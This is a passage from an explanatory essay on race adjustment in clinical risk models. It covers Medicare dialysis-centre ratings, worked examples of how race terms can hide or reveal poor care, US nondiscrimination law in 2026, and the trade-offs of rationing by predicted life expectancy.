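Risk models are also used to judge the people who provide care. Medicare, the American public insurance programme that covers most people with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres partly on their patients' deaths. Because some centres have sicker patients than others, Medicare uses a model to estimate how many deaths to expect at each centre, given its patients. A centre with more deaths than expected gets a poor rating.

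The formula has used race and ethnicity, but in July 2025 federal officials stopped collecting them on several forms, including the one staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. That form also supplies the national database on kidney failure, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements*, so researchers lose the information too.

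Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation, published in November, that used data from 2017 to 2020 to calculate ratings for 6,895 dialysis centres with and without race and ethnicity. When race and ethnicity were left out, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse category. Centres that served disadvantaged patients had generally had worse ratings when the formula included race, and that gap almost disappeared when it was removed.

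No patient lived or died differently in the simulation. The direction of the change implies that the formula had expected fewer deaths among Black patients than among other patients with the same recorded characteristics. Here is an invented example in which 15% of Black patients and 20% of White patients die under average care, and 40% of all patients are Black:

| | Centre with 80 Black and 20 White patients | Centre with 20 Black and 80 White patients |
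|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 18 | 19 |
| Expected deaths, with race | 16 | 19 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Expected deaths, without race | 18 | 18 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.00 | 1.06 |

With race in the formula, the first centre has two more deaths than expected. Without race, the first centre looks average and the second looks slightly worse than average, even though it did nothing wrong. In this case, removing race from the formula hides the first centre's poor care for Black patients.

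Adjusting for race can also hide poor care at the centres that cause a disparity. Suppose 16% of patients of either race die in good centres and 20% die in bad ones, and that all the Black patients go to the bad ones. A formula that includes race predicts a 20% death rate for Black patients, so the bad centres' ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.00. Without race, the formula predicts 17.6% everywhere, and the bad centres' ratio rises to 1.14.

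An adjustment should therefore account for what patients bring with them, but not for the quality of the care being judged. If centres have mixed populations, analysts can help to separate the two by estimating the effect of race from comparisons between patients at the same centre. This prevents a centre's poor care from being mistaken for a characteristic of its patients. Analysts could also publish each centre's results separately for Black and White patients, which would show whether a centre treats one group worse. Both methods require data on patients' race.

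The Medicare pattern looks more like the first case. Worse centres can't explain why Black patients on dialysis die less often than expected. AJMC's *Dialysis Outcomes Tied to Nephrologist Facility Quality, Widening Racial Inequities* reports that Black patients have less access to high-quality dialysis centres, which fits the worse ratings. This is separate evidence only if the study measured quality differently.

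The lower death rate among Black dialysis patients could come from an injustice elsewhere. If healthy White patients leave dialysis for a transplant more often than equally healthy Black patients, the White patients who remain will be sicker. Including a race term in the model would then be fair to the dialysis centres, which don't control who gets a kidney, but access to transplants would still need investigation.

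The simulation can't predict future ratings. Medicare hasn't made clear how it will calculate them without the missing data, and it could change the rest of the formula at the same time.

### American law in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and paper tools such as triage flowcharts (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*), and their uses include risk prediction (Fierce Healthcare, *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*). Providers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination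 when they use such tools (ADA News, *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care*). This duty applies from 1 May 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations*, 2024).

The duty to search for risky tools applies to those that use race or another protected characteristic as an input. The general ban on discrimination still covers race-blind models, but the rule doesn't explicitly require hospitals to look for race-blind models that underestimate a group's risk.

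A model that reconstructs race from other data is a harder case. HHS's commentary on the 2024 rule describes proxy discrimination, in which a provider or insurer uses a seemingly neutral criterion so closely tied to a group that it has the same effect as naming the group. HHS was discussing insurance benefits, and it chose to judge such claims case by case instead of adding the concept to the rule.

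In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that dealt with gender identity. The court did not strike down the provision on decision tools, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the provisions it left in place remain in force.

The larger change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Federal agencies' regulations under Title VI had also covered disparate impact, where a policy harms one racial group more than others, even unintentionally. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations in December 2025. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect, but HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

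HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged "racial balancing" by organisations afraid of enforcement. NHeLP, a health-law advocacy group, had objected that the Justice Department's rule would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to find and remedy. Both concerns are reasonable for clinical models. A hospital judged only on disparities might adjust its scores so that groups with unequal risks have the same average. But when a race-blind model underestimates Black women's cancer risk, the harm is unintended, and the Title VI regulations no longer cover it.

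A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains, so removing the provisions mainly reduces government enforcement. HHS also deleted a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. That weakens the legal position of a health service that wants to reserve scarce places by race.

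LeadingAge notes that the July changes apply only to Title VI. The Section 1557 duty on decision tools therefore survives, but it's unclear what HHS will now count as discrimination when it enforces that duty. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of both laws in admissions to Duke University's medical school. The case shows that HHS is using Section 1557 alongside Title VI, but it doesn't decide whether a race term in a risk model is lawful.

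Federal policy has thus moved towards anticlassification. A hospital's lawyers are likely to see more legal risk in a model that openly uses race than in a race-blind one that is miscalibrated, whichever is better for patients. Adding more detailed inputs looks safer than adding race. In 2024 HHS said that programmes to improve a particular population's health were acceptable if they didn't discriminate on a protected ground, and it suggested using social circumstances to identify people. But social measures have often failed to remove the miscalibration.

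Hospitals can still set their own standards. Runquist (2026) wrote *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* for the executives who buy these tools. The paper includes a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model, and discusses how well its advice holds up as federal requirements narrow.

### Correcting the estimate and removing the cause

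In most cases, a difference in outcomes can be both corrected for and treated as a sign of injustice. A clinic can give a woman a statin because living beside a busy road has raised her risk, while the city moves the traffic. If the city succeeds, the clinic has to update its model. Suppose cleaner air lowers group B's risks from 8% and 16% to group A's 5% and 10%. The old race-aware model would still predict an average risk of 12% for group B, where the true average is now 7.5%, an E/O ratio of 1.6. A clinic that never rechecked the model would keep treating people based on their old, higher risks.

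Kidney transplantation is an example of doing both. The old kidney equation raised Black patients' estimates of kidney function, which could delay their placement on the waiting list. Replacing the equation helps future patients but doesn't restore the time that earlier patients lost. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people have had their waiting times changed under a policy meant to repair the harm. Such a remedy is hard to reconcile with strict anticlassification, because identifying the people affected requires looking at recorded race. Defenders of the policy can answer that it corrects an earlier racial classification and selects people by how the equation affected them.

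A real conflict arises when a more accurate prediction would lower a group's priority because of harm the group has already suffered. Ladin and colleagues warn that race may affect an estimate of life expectancy differently from an estimate of risk, and say developers should consider the two separately. Suppose a health service has one place left in a treatment programme and wants to give it to whoever would gain more years of life. Group A makes up 80% of the population and group B 20%. The treatment always prevents the death it targets.

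| | Patient in group A | Patient in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying without treatment | 10% | 12% |
| Years of life left if the treatment works | 12 | 9 |
| Expected gain in years, race in both estimates | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Expected gain in years, race only in the risk estimate | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Expected gain in years, race in neither | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Including race in both estimates makes them most accurate and gives the place to the patient in group A. The patient in group B loses it because people in her group die younger, perhaps from years of bad air and poor care. GUIDE's rule for rationing would favour using race only in the risk estimate, which would give the place to the patient in group B but reduce the expected years of life overall by about 0.12. Anticlassification would leave race out of both estimates, giving the two patients an equal claim.
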